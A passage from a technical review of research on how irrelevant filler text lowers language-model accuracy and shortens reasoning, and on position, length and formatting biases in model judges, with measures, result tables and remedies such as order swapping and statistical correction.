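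In one version, the filler was repeated copies of the two relevant paragraphs, so the models didn't have to search for them or ignore anything else. Accuracy still fell with length, though less for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Extracts from unrelated books usually lowered accuracy more than paragraphs from similar questions did, the opposite of what the earlier experiments with distractors would suggest. Some of the loss came from models replying more often, as inputs grew, that the text didn't contain enough information, which counted as wrong. A chain of thought helped most of the models, but only GPT-4 benefited more from it with longer inputs.

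A model could fail these questions because it didn't find the facts or because it found them but reasoned badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out the first explanation in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the facts at the start, the question at the end and essays in between, and checked in a separate run whether the model could recite the facts and question word for word. With 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited both correctly for 970 of 1,000 MMLU questions, but its accuracy in answering the questions fell by 24.2%.

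Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with spaces, and later with masked tokens, which the model's attention could not use. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list fell from 97% to 47%, and Mistral 7B's fell from 66% to 32%. Masked filler changes only the distance between the facts and the question, so its content can't explain the loss. But accuracy also fell when the spaces came before the facts, which left the facts right next to the question, so distance can't be the whole explanation.

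A model that can recite facts on request doesn't necessarily use them when solving the problem. In at least one case, though, the model found the facts and still failed. After 25,000 spaces, it correctly worked out that x2 was 100, then responded that it didn't have the value of x2 and so couldn't calculate x2 + 46.

The losses were generally smaller in two of the three commercial models. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 1.0 on MMLU and none on the addition task, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. Du and colleagues report that the third model, Claude, lost 67.6 points on MMLU, but they also list identical results for it on two other tasks, which suggests a mistake in Claude's figures. The clearest evidence for the general claim in the paper's title therefore comes from two small open models.

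Du and colleagues' remedy is to have the model recite the relevant text and then answer from a new, short prompt containing only that text. With 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a document question-answering test. Like the filters in the previous section, the method fails if the recited text leaves out something the model needs.

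Input length may also matter less than it seems in agent tasks, where a model works through many dependent steps and its input grows along the way. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared ordinary runs with runs that had extra padding. Padding lowered success but didn't make it fall faster as the number of steps grew. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 in ordinary runs and 0.67 in padded ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Limiting how much of the history the model could see made the decline steeper, so cutting old text from an agent's input can do more harm than good.

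### Shorter reasoning after irrelevant text

Thinking models can lose accuracy for another reason, which is that irrelevant text makes them check their work less. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, labelled as old data, before 400 olympiad mathematics problems. All five models they tested wrote less reasoning and solved fewer problems:

| Model | Accuracy without filler (%) | Accuracy with filler (%) | Reasoning tokens without filler | Reasoning tokens with filler |
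|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |

The Shakespeare plays didn't seem to confuse the models. When Rodionov and colleagues read Qwen3-32B's reasoning on easier problems, they found only brief remarks dismissing the plays as irrelevant. Replacing them with mathematical lemmas and proofs also made almost no difference to the two models tested this way.

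Filler mainly shortened the reasoning that came after the model's first candidate answer. With filler, Qwen3-32B reached that answer 12% sooner but wrote 36% less afterward. To test whether filler caused this, the researchers took reasoning that was almost finished, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model continue with different amounts of filler in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no filler, 26% with 128 tokens of filler and 46% with 16,000. Because the reasoning up to that point was identical, this is good evidence that the filler made the model more likely to stop.

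Shorter reasoning doesn't always reduce accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash shortened its reasoning the most, by 74%, when it answered a science question after an unrelated one in the same conversation, and its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. In mathematics, accuracy fell mostly on the harder problems, where checking is more likely to catch an error.

Making the model reason longer also recovers only part of the loss. When Rodionov and colleagues added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of Gemma's reasoning, its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the filler still present and to 71.8% with the filler removed. They also trained the small model Olmo-3-7B on examples with irrelevant text. The training almost eliminated the shortening of its reasoning, but filler still reduced its accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before.

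Lee and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, found that distractors similar to the question made reasoning longer as accuracy fell. Obviously irrelevant text seems to shorten it, so the length of a model's reasoning is a poor indicator of whether the context has reduced accuracy.

### Measuring the change on each question

These studies mainly report average accuracy, which can stay the same while many individual answers change. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, instead measured the change on each question. They made ten filler contexts of 10,000 tokens each from pseudo-words, random strings of three to eight letters such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa". They put these before questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) and SimpleQA (short factual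 questions). They used 190 questions from GPQA and 500 from each of the others.

Each of the eight models answered every question 20 times without filler and twice with each of the ten contexts. The models used no reasoning, or the lowest setting if it couldn't be turned off. For question *i*, the change is

Δᵢ = (share correct with filler) − (share correct without filler)

Zhang and colleagues define *instability* as the average size of this change, ignoring its direction:

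instability = (1/N) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

where N is the number of questions. *Worst-tail degradation* is the average loss among the tenth of questions that lose the most. If Δ₍₁₎ is the lowest value, Δ₍₂₎ the next lowest and so on, and m is N/10 rounded up, then

worst-tail degradation = −(1/m) × (Δ₍₁₎ + Δ₍₂₎ + … + Δ₍ₘ₎)

Suppose a test has ten questions. Adding filler raises the model's accuracy by 50 points on one question, lowers it by 50 points on another and doesn't change it on the other eight. The average change is 0, but instability is (50 + 50)/10 = 10 points. The worst tenth is a single question, so worst-tail degradation is 50 points.

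These measures can still miss some changes. Because Δᵢ averages over all ten contexts, a question scores 0 if five contexts make it easier and the other five make it harder by the same amount. The measures also don't count a switch from one wrong answer to another.

Chance inflates both measures. If a model gets a question right half the time, its scores in two sets of 20 identical runs will differ by about 12.5 points on average. Chance inflates worst-tail degradation even more, because that measure selects the questions with the largest apparent losses. To estimate this effect, Zhang and colleagues drew random samples from the runs without filler and treated some of them as if they had filler. They did this 1,000 times and subtracted the average result from the measured one. GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation on GPQA was 28.9 points before the correction, of which 16.8 were noise.

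The researchers also checked the results by using half of the runs to pick the worst tenth of questions and the other half to measure the loss. This gave slightly higher figures in most cases, such as 15.6 points for GPT-5.5 on GPQA, so the correction probably doesn't exaggerate the effect. The figures are uncertain because the worst tenth of GPQA is only 19 questions. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5 ran from 6.9 to 24.4 points.

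### Results for eight models

The table gives the change in average accuracy and the worst-tail degradation after noise correction, both in percentage points. HLE stands for Humanity's Last Exam.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, average | MMLU-Pro, worst tenth | GPQA, average | GPQA, worst tenth | HLE, average | HLE, worst tenth | SimpleQA, average | SimpleQA, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
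| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 10.0 | +0.6 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 4.3 | −0.9 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 26.2 | −0.8 | 21.7 | −1.5 | 18.8 | +0.4 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 19.7 | −0.9 | 22.7 | −0.2 | 5.4 | −0.7 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 15.9 | −0.2 | 7.7 | −0.2 | 4.2 | −5.9 | 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 21.4 | +0.6 | 22.7 | −1.1 | 15.6 | −0.4 | 20.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 | 47.3 | −3.0 | 53.2 | 0.0 | 12.2 | −1.8 | 51.6 |
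| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 | 15.3 | −2.1 | 8.5 | −0.2 | 3.3 | −0.5 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 17.6 | +8.5 | 21.5 | +0.7 | 10.6 | −2.0 | 34.4 |

Adding filler changed GPT-5.5's average accuracy by at most 0.9 points, but accuracy on the worst tenth of questions fell by up to 12.2 points. For Mistral-Large-3, the worst tenth lost up to 53.2 points. A loss of 10 points on a tenth of the questions lowers the average by only one point, so small gains elsewhere can hide it. Some averages did change more, rising by 8.5 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA and falling by 5.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SimpleQA. The low figures on Humanity's Last Exam are less reassuring than they look, because GPT-4.1 answered only 3.8% of those questions correctly without filler and its accuracy could not fall much further.

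Filler made some questions harder for GPT-5.4, such as "Compute 22 / 2 + 9". Without filler, the model first wrote 19, then corrected itself to 20. With filler, it kept 19 as its answer. Filler helped on another question, which asked for the lowest price at which a manufacturer avoids a short-term loss on a saw with $13 in direct costs and $10 in overheads. GPT-5.4 wrongly included the overheads without filler but correctly answered $13 with filler.

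*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found that accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness across models and datasets, which suggests that robustness will mostly improve as models become more accurate. Some of this link is unavoidable, because a model that is almost always right can't change many of its answers. But models with similar accuracy can differ a lot in robustness. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4.1 and Mistral-Large-3 scored 78.0% and 74.9% without filler, but their worst tenths lost 19.7 and 47.3 points, respectively.

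Training can also raise both accuracy and instability. In a separate test with 1,000 tokens of filler, Zhang and colleagues compared the base version of Gemma 4 12B with the version trained to follow instructions. The trained version had higher accuracy on MMLU (78.5% versus 58.5%) but also greater worst-tail degradation (40.7 points versus 24.5).

### Why different models fail on different questions

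Filler tended to affect different questions in different models, which is evidence against some questions being inherently fragile. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' per-question changes was 0.00. Zhang and colleagues also listed the tenth of questions that lost the most in each model. The number of questions on both of two models' lists, divided by the number on either list, averaged 0.09, compared with about 0.05 for lists drawn at random.

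Each model has a fairly stable set of affected questions, so random variation doesn't explain the lack of overlap between models. When Zhang and colleagues split each model's runs in half, the changes in the two halves correlated at 0.60 to 0.87 on MMLU-Pro, depending on the model. They estimate that even with random variation, a true correlation of 0.30 between models would have appeared as at least 0.22.

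The cause seems to lie more in the model than in the wording of the question. Three model judges rated how ambiguous each question was, and their ratings didn't predict how GPT-5.4's accuracy would change. The model's own uncertainty weakly predicted the size of the change, but not whether accuracy would rise or fall. Accuracy tended to change more on questions that GPT-5.4 got right only some of the time without filler, with a correlation of 0.21 after the researchers removed the noise shared by the two measurements. Two models with the same overall score can be unsure about different questions, which would explain some of the lack of overlap, but a correlation of 0.21 leaves most of it unexplained.

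Further training can change which questions are affected, even within one model family. The correlation between the base and instruction-trained versions of Gemma was 0.01. A developer therefore can't find the fragile questions once and reuse the list for the next version.

### More filler and more reasoning

Adding even ten tokens of pseudo-words measurably changed GPT-5.4's and GPT-5.5's accuracy on individual questions. More filler generally had a larger effect. On the worst-affected questions, GPT-5.4's accuracy loss kept growing as the filler increased to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100.

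Longer filler also affected different questions than shorter filler did. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens of filler correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.5 were 0.54 and 0.24. Length therefore does more than strengthen an existing effect, and a test with a short passage won't show which answers a long one would change.

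Reasoning reduced the problem. Raising GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced both measures on MMLU-Pro and nearly closed the gap with GPT-5.5. A chain of thought lowered GPT-4.1's worst-tail degradation from 19.7 points to 6.4 on MMLU-Pro, but only from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA, where a model that doesn't know a fact can't easily work it out. Going from medium to high effort did not further reduce worst-tail degradation for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. High effort removed most of GPT-5.4's calculation errors, but the model still sometimes answered a different question from the one asked or applied the wrong rule.

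Rodionov and colleagues found that filler shortened reasoning, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests this did not happen with every model. At high effort on MMLU-Pro, filler cut gpt-oss-120b's reasoning from 2,041 tokens to 1,631, but GPT-5.5's hardly changed and GPT-5.4's grew slightly. The two results don't conflict, because Zhang and colleagues used much less filler and mostly easier questions. The results show that a model's answers can change without its reasoning getting shorter.

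### From pseudo-words to real documents

Pseudo-words make a clean test because they contain no information about the question, so adding them should not change a model's answer. But they are unlike almost anything a user would send, and some of the effect could come from that strangeness. Tests with pseudo-words also can't show what happens when a document contains a plausible but wrong answer.

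Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-5.4 with random web pages, random real tokens and conversations in which the model had already answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. All three caused instability on MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. The conversations caused the most, perhaps because they looked most like the task. Of the four types, pseudo-words caused the highest worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro and the lowest on SimpleQA, so their effect is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the effect of real text.

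The different types of filler affected some of the same questions, with average correlations of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. Pseudo-words can show that a model is sensitive to irrelevant context, but they only weakly predict which answers a particular web page or conversation will change.

Average accuracy can also fall with real text. Three of the studies tested gpt-oss-120b on GPQA. In Zhang and colleagues' test, pseudo-words lowered its accuracy from 63.4% to 61.3%. In Lee and colleagues' test, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 75.3% with a random document and to 65.9% with a random chat history. In Rodionov and colleagues' test, 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare lowered it from 78.3% to 57.6%. The studies used different prompts and amounts of reasoning, so the type of text isn't the only possible reason for these differences. Still, a developer who had seen only the pseudo-word result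 would have badly underestimated the drop with Shakespeare.

All three studies also used questions that the model could answer without the added text. When people give a model a long document, they usually want it to use some of the document, so the model can't safely ignore all of it as it could an added Shakespeare play.

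## Experiments on model judges: swapped order and padded answers

A model judge usually receives a question and two answers labelled A and B, and replies with the letter of the one it judges better. Some prompts also let it declare a tie or ask it to rate the size of the difference. The task is like the comparisons of résumés and paint colours, but benchmarks such as Arena-Hard combine thousands of the verdicts to rank models, and developers also use them to choose training data for other models. Random errors largely average out over thousands of verdicts, but a bias that always favours the same kind of answer remains.

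The first reports of bias in model judges date from 2023. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced the MT-Bench benchmark and described position and length biases. As Ayyagari recounts, they also found that GPT-4's verdicts matched people's preferences more than 80% of the time. Peiyi Wang and colleagues demonstrated position bias and proposed remedies based on swapping the order of the answers.

### The swap test

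Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, let judges choose from five verdicts and converted them to numbers, from +2 ("A much better") through 0 (a tie) to −2 ("B much better"). Suppose the judge compares answers X and Y. Let *q* be its preference for X over Y, and *b* the bonus it gives to whichever answer is in slot A. With X in slot A,

forward score = q + b

After the swap, a preference for X counts against slot A, while the slot bonus stays where it was:

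reversed score = −q + b

Adding the two equations removes *q*, and subtracting them removes *b*:

b = (forward + reversed) / 2

q = (forward − reversed) / 2

If the judge replies "A slightly better" (+1) when X is first and "A much better" (+2) when Y is first, then b = 1.5 and q = −0.5. The judge chose the first answer both times, but more firmly when that answer was Y, so the two verdicts together favour Y. A tester who ran only the order with X first would have recorded a win for X.

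Gondara and colleagues ran the test on 500 answers per judge, each paired with a fixed comparison answer to the same question. The average slot bias was −0.33 for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, which favoured the second answer, and +0.89 for Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, which strongly favoured the first. The correlation between *q* and the difference in the two answers' GPT-4 ratings was 0.44 for DeepSeek, 0.37 for Qwen and only 0.10 for Nemotron, so Nemotron's scores in this format mostly reflected position.

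The algebra relies on the assumptions that the step from a tie to "slightly better" equals the step from "slightly better" to "much better", and that the slot bonus is the same in both orders. Each verdict also contains some noise, so averages over many pairs are more trustworthy than the result for any one pair.

Another problem, which Gondara and colleagues mention, is that the scale stops at −2 and +2. If q = 3 and b = 0.5, the scores should be 3.5 and −2.5, but the judge can only give +2 and −2, so the formula returns a slot bias of 0. The same judge would show its full bias on evenly matched answers. A bounded scale can therefore make a constant bias appear to affect only close contests.

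Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, avoid the ends of the scale by using log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit. In their model, the log-odds that the judge picks X over Y are

X first: 2θ + 2β

X second: 2θ − 2β

where θ is the preference for X and β is the bias towards the first slot. Here the difference between the two lines gives the bias, because both refer to X instead of to slot A. Judges normally return a letter and not a probability, so β has to be estimated from many swapped pairs.

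Neither version can detect length bias. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't change their lengths, so *q* or θ includes any preference for long answers as well as any preference for good ones.

### Differences between judges

*Reliability without Validity* has the widest comparison, with 21 judges on MT-Bench in both orders. Its measure of position bias is

position bias = |share of comparisons won by the first answer − 0.5|

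The results ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge, to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Small and cheap models tended to score worse, but there were many exceptions. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.013. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.125. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning in the seven models that had it, so those models' scores don't reflect normal use.

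A score near zero doesn't mean that a judge rarely flips. If ties are impossible, a pair with a consistent winner gives one win to each slot, and only the flips can move the first slot's share away from 50%. Call the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first answer both times *P* (primacy) and the share on which it picks the second both times *R* (recency). Then

position bias = |P − R| / 2

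flip rate = P + R

The flip rate is therefore at least twice the position bias, which would put Qwen 3 8B's at 38% or more. A judge with a low position bias can still have a high flip rate, because flips towards the first and second slots cancel out in the position-bias score.

A study of news summaries shows how much this can hide. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* at nearly equal length. Four judges then compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. The researchers ran everything twice, once with the article before the summaries and once with it after them. The table gives percentages of pairs.

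| Judge and layout | First both times | Second both times | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 52.3 | 1.0 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article last | 7.2 | 25.5 | 32.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, article first | 10.7 | 17.3 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, article last | 10.2 | 35.8 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5-mini, article first | 15.4 | 11.7 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, article last | 8.4 | 40.2 | 48.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, article first | 19.3 | 5.9 | 25.2 |
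| gpt-oss-120b, article last | 11.3 | 12.3 | 23.7 |

With the article last, gpt-oss-120b would have a position bias of 0.005, among the best scores in the 21-judge comparison. Yet it flipped its verdict on nearly a quarter of the pairs.

Moving the article reversed which position three of the four judges preferred. In seven of the eight rows, the judge leaned towards the summary next to the article. This suggests that position bias isn't a fixed trait of a model, but the pattern may not extend to other prompts. In the *BayesJudge* experiments, which also placed the source text first, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both favoured the second summary.

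Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same slot in both orders on 795 pairs of summaries, and that slot was the second on 794 of them. GPT-4o-mini chose the second on 273 of its 300 such pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 68 of 106. Zhang and colleagues estimated a β of −2.35 for Haiku, which means the second of two equally good summaries would be about 110 times as likely to win as the first. But on MT-Bench, Haiku's position bias was only 0.041. Part of the reason may be that the summaries prompt required a single letter with no explanation, though the texts and instructions also differed. A tester can't assume that a judge measured on one task will behave the same way on another.

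Slot bias can also affect which answers enter training data. Gondara and colleagues had judges compare the candidate answers to each prompt in a small tournament, with the candidate listed earlier always in slot A. On prompts with four candidates, Nemotron chose the one listed first 67.5% of the time and DeepSeek chose the one listed last 44.6% of the time, compared with 25% if position had no influence. Models trained on half of DeepSeek's tournament winners still beat models trained on randomly chosen answers, according to three of four evaluation judges. The experiment was too small to show whether the bias in the training data made the trained models worse than an unbiased tournament would have.

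### Close contests and ties

Judges generally flip more when the decision is harder. *Reliability without Validity* measured flips for 16 judges on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench, a set of harder comparisons where one answer is objectively correct. The median flip rate rose from about 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B went from 7.7% to 25.3% and GPT-4o-mini from 12.7% to 38.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, perhaps because its problems were not hard for them.

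Similarity between the texts poorly predicts which pairs a judge will flip on. Zarei and colleagues scored how close the summaries in each pair were in meaning, and the average similarity was 0.876 for pairs with a flip and 0.868 for the rest. They suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't tell which summary is better. Nearly all of the pairs were close paraphrases, so similarity varied little, and two summaries can be similar in meaning even when one contains a serious error.

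Two identical answers look like the closest contest possible, but they are an easy case for a judge that can call a tie. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on identical pairs, found position biases of at most 0.04 and called the bias negligible. One of the five was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.125 on ordinary MT-Bench pairs in the 21-judge comparison. Gondara and colleagues' results point to an explanation. DeepSeek and Qwen called a tie on 95.8% and 99.6% of identical pairs, yet both leaned towards the second slot when the answers differed. Recognising a duplicate is easier than weighing two different answers, so this test can miss a bias that matters in practice. (It did catch Nemotron, which called a tie only 42.3% of the time.)

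Forcing a judge to pick a winner also hides how many contests are close. If a judge picks X in 60% of forced choices, it may prefer X in 60% of cases and Y in 40%. Or it may prefer X in 30% and Y in 20%, have no preference in the other 50%, and pick X in 60% of those. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

Offering a tie does not necessarily make a judge more consistent. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option to the same prompt, full reversals became less common in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. But judges often called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. If those cases are counted as disagreements, the total rose in six of the eight combinations. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, but another 26.4% of pairs switched between a tie and a winner.

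DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never chose the tie option, but adding it still raised the judge's flip rate with the article first from 53.2% to 69.8%. Because the option changed the model's choices between A and B, flip rates from prompts with and without a tie option are not comparable, even for the same judge and the same texts.

### Noise from rerunning a judge

Some of the verdicts that flipped after a swap would have flipped anyway. Zarei and colleagues sent each judge identical prompts three times for 50 of the articles, with the article last. The next table compares the percentage of verdicts that changed between identical runs with the percentage that flipped after a swap, both without a tie option.

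| Judge | Changed on rerun | Changed on swap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6 | 45.9 | 44.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8 | 48.6 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1 | 32.7 | 28.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.9 | 23.7 | 8.8 |

The first column is the noise floor. Noise accounts for almost none of GPT-4o-mini's flips but well over half of gpt-oss-120b's, which also explains why gpt-oss-120b's flips went almost equally in both directions. The two noisy judges, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b, are reasoning models. GPT-5-mini's interface has no temperature setting, and gpt-oss-120b picks tokens partly at random while it reasons.

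The overall flip rate was much steadier than the individual verdicts. It varied by 1.3 to 5.3 points across the three runs, depending on the judge. A judge's flip rate can therefore be reliable even when no one can predict which pairs will flip.

When Ayyagari reran Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard, 4.9% of verdicts changed. This noise came from the roughly one comparison in eight where the verdict varied at all. In those comparisons, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, so the verdict was not far from a coin toss. In a smaller test with the two answers in both orders, Claude Haiku 4.5's noise was nearly the same in each order, at 2.86% and 2.89%.

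Noise affects rankings more with some judges than with others. The top group of models never changed between reruns with Gemini as the judge, but with the noisier Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs. Changing the judge affected results more than rerunning the same one. Ayyagari listed 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held in every rerun with Gemini, but only eight held with every judge that evaluated them.

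### Padded and shortened answers

To isolate length, Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding new facts. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the long version minus the share in which it preferred the short one:

| Judge | Length score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
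| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Three judges favoured padding and Claude penalised it. The evidence for Claude is weaker, since −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50. Soumik counted any preference as bias, but some of the preference for long versions may be reasonable, because an elaboration can make an answer easier to follow even if it adds no facts.

Soumik also cut 25 full answers to about 40% of their length, ending each at a complete sentence. All five judges mostly preferred the full version, with accuracies from 88% to 100%. A judge that chose only by length would pass this test as easily as one that chose by completeness. For Claude and GPT-4o, the test still rules out a simple preference for short answers.

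*Reliability without Validity*, by contrast, concludes that length bias in judges is now small and that testers no longer need to give it prominence. It measures the bias as the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between two ordinary MT-Bench answers, which was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But the correlation was near zero for both Llama 3.3 70B (0.001) and Claude Sonnet 4 (0.004), although Llama favored padded answers in Soumik's test and Claude did not. The measure evidently doesn't detect how judges respond to padding. The values are also surprisingly low, since even an unbiased judge should produce some correlation if better answers tend to be longer.

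Before Zarei and colleagues equalised the lengths of their summaries, they found a correlation of 0.25, and the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons. They then set a target of a tenth of the article's length and had a program count the words in each summary and send it back to the model until it was within 10% of that target. After this, the longer summary won 57% of the time, and the average length gap between winner and loser shrank from 13 or 14 words to about one.

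The drop shows that uneven length had influenced the rankings, but not how much of the 74% was bias. GLM-4.5-Air's typical first draft was only 23% of the requested length, so it must have left out facts that the others included, and a good judge would mark it down for that. A one-word difference in length is unlikely to explain the remaining 57%. The slightly longer summaries probably also tended to contain slightly more information.

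Length also has to compete with formatting. On Soumik's pairs with the same content as plain prose and with headings and lists, four of the five judges preferred the formatted version by 0.40 to 0.76 on the same kind of score, more than Llama's or Gemini's preference for padding in most cases. Two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on a sample of these pairs. Long answers often have more formatting, so a comparison of ordinary answers can mistake one preference for the other. (The next section asks how far human voters share the taste for length.)

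### Swapping and reasoning as remedies

Soumik compared remedies for the same five judges on two benchmarks. In the swap remedy, the judge gives a verdict in each order, and the result is a tie if the two verdicts differ. In the reasoning remedy, the judge writes a step-by-step analysis before giving a verdict. The combined remedy uses both and adds a scoring guide with five criteria. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the correct label. The labels in MT-Bench (400 comparisons) come from human preferences. LLMBar (200 comparisons) is adversarial, meaning that one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal meant to mislead the judge.

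| Judge | MT-Bench, no remedy | Swap | Reasoning | Combined | LLMBar, no remedy | Swap | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
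| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

On MT-Bench, the combined remedy gave the best result for three of the five judges, and the other two hardly changed under any remedy. On LLMBar, swapping the order lowered accuracy for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

Accuracy falls because the swap remedy turns disagreements between the two orders into ties. Suppose a judge compares 100 adversarial pairs. It picks the right answer in both orders on 70, the wrong answer in both orders on 10, and flips on 20. With a single order, it gets about half of those 20 right, so its accuracy is about 80%. With the swap remedy, all 20 become ties. Every LLMBar pair has a winner, so a tie is always wrong, and accuracy falls to 70%. The loss is half the flip rate, so GPT-4o's loss of 11.1 points would correspond to flips on about 22% of pairs.

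The score drops because the judge now declares ties where it used to guess, and the scoring gives no credit for ties. The judge is still as good at telling good answers from bad. If a tie earned half a point, both methods would score 80. The tie rule lowers scores less on MT-Bench because its human labels include ties. If a verdict must name a winner, a tester could ask for graded scores and average them as in the swap test, which keeps the difference in strength that the tie rule discards. Soumik did not test this version.

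Reasoning first was the safest single remedy. It never lowered accuracy on either benchmark, and it raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar by 13 points. It can also reduce the number of ties that swapping produces. Claude's two verdicts led to a tie on 32.8% of MT-Bench pairs with swapping alone, but on 12.5% with the combined remedy. None of the remedies consistently reduced the preference for padding. Equalising the answers' lengths before judging addresses that preference more directly, provided the rewriting doesn't remove anything important.

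Zarei and colleagues tested another form of reasoning, in which the judge analyzed each summary without seeing the other, so that order could not affect the analyses. The judge then compared the summaries in both orders, using the same two analyses each time, on four criteria such as informativeness and fluency. With the article last and neither the analyses nor a tie option, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts differed between the two orders in 82.2% of comparisons. Adding the analyses alone reduced this to 63.2%, a tie option alone to 61.1%, and both to 36.4%. Across all judges and layouts, using both cut disagreement by 44% to 65%.

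Those reductions start from a high baseline, because judging criterion by criterion had raised disagreement in most cases. The full method still did better in seven of eight cases than simply asking for the better summary, although the two measures aren't identical. Most of the new consistency came from ties. The judges called a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner twice on only 9% to 29%. When GPT-4o-mini picked a winner in both orders, the two picks differed about half of the time. The method is more useful for detecting unstable judgments than for improving them.

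### Statistical correction and auditing

Another approach is to leave the verdicts alone and estimate the slot bias afterwards. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, give every competing item a score *s* and every judge a single order term *b*. The log-odds that the judge prefers item i to item j are

log-odds = sᵢ − sⱼ + b if i comes first

log-odds = sᵢ − sⱼ − b if i comes second

When a judge has a strong position bias, averaging its choices over the two orders pulls the result towards an even split, as with the résumés and paint colours, so contests look closer than they are. Estimating *b* separately avoids this if the model is right.

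The correction doesn't need every pair in both orders, either. Suppose a judge sees X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. Adding up the log-odds cancels all the scores:

(s_X − s_Y + b) + (s_Y − s_Z + b) + (s_Z − s_X + b) = 3b

If A is compared with B, B with C, and C with A, and the item shown first tends to win each time, no set of scores can explain the results, so the statistical model attributes them to order. This makes the method useful for existing data in which nobody balanced the order.

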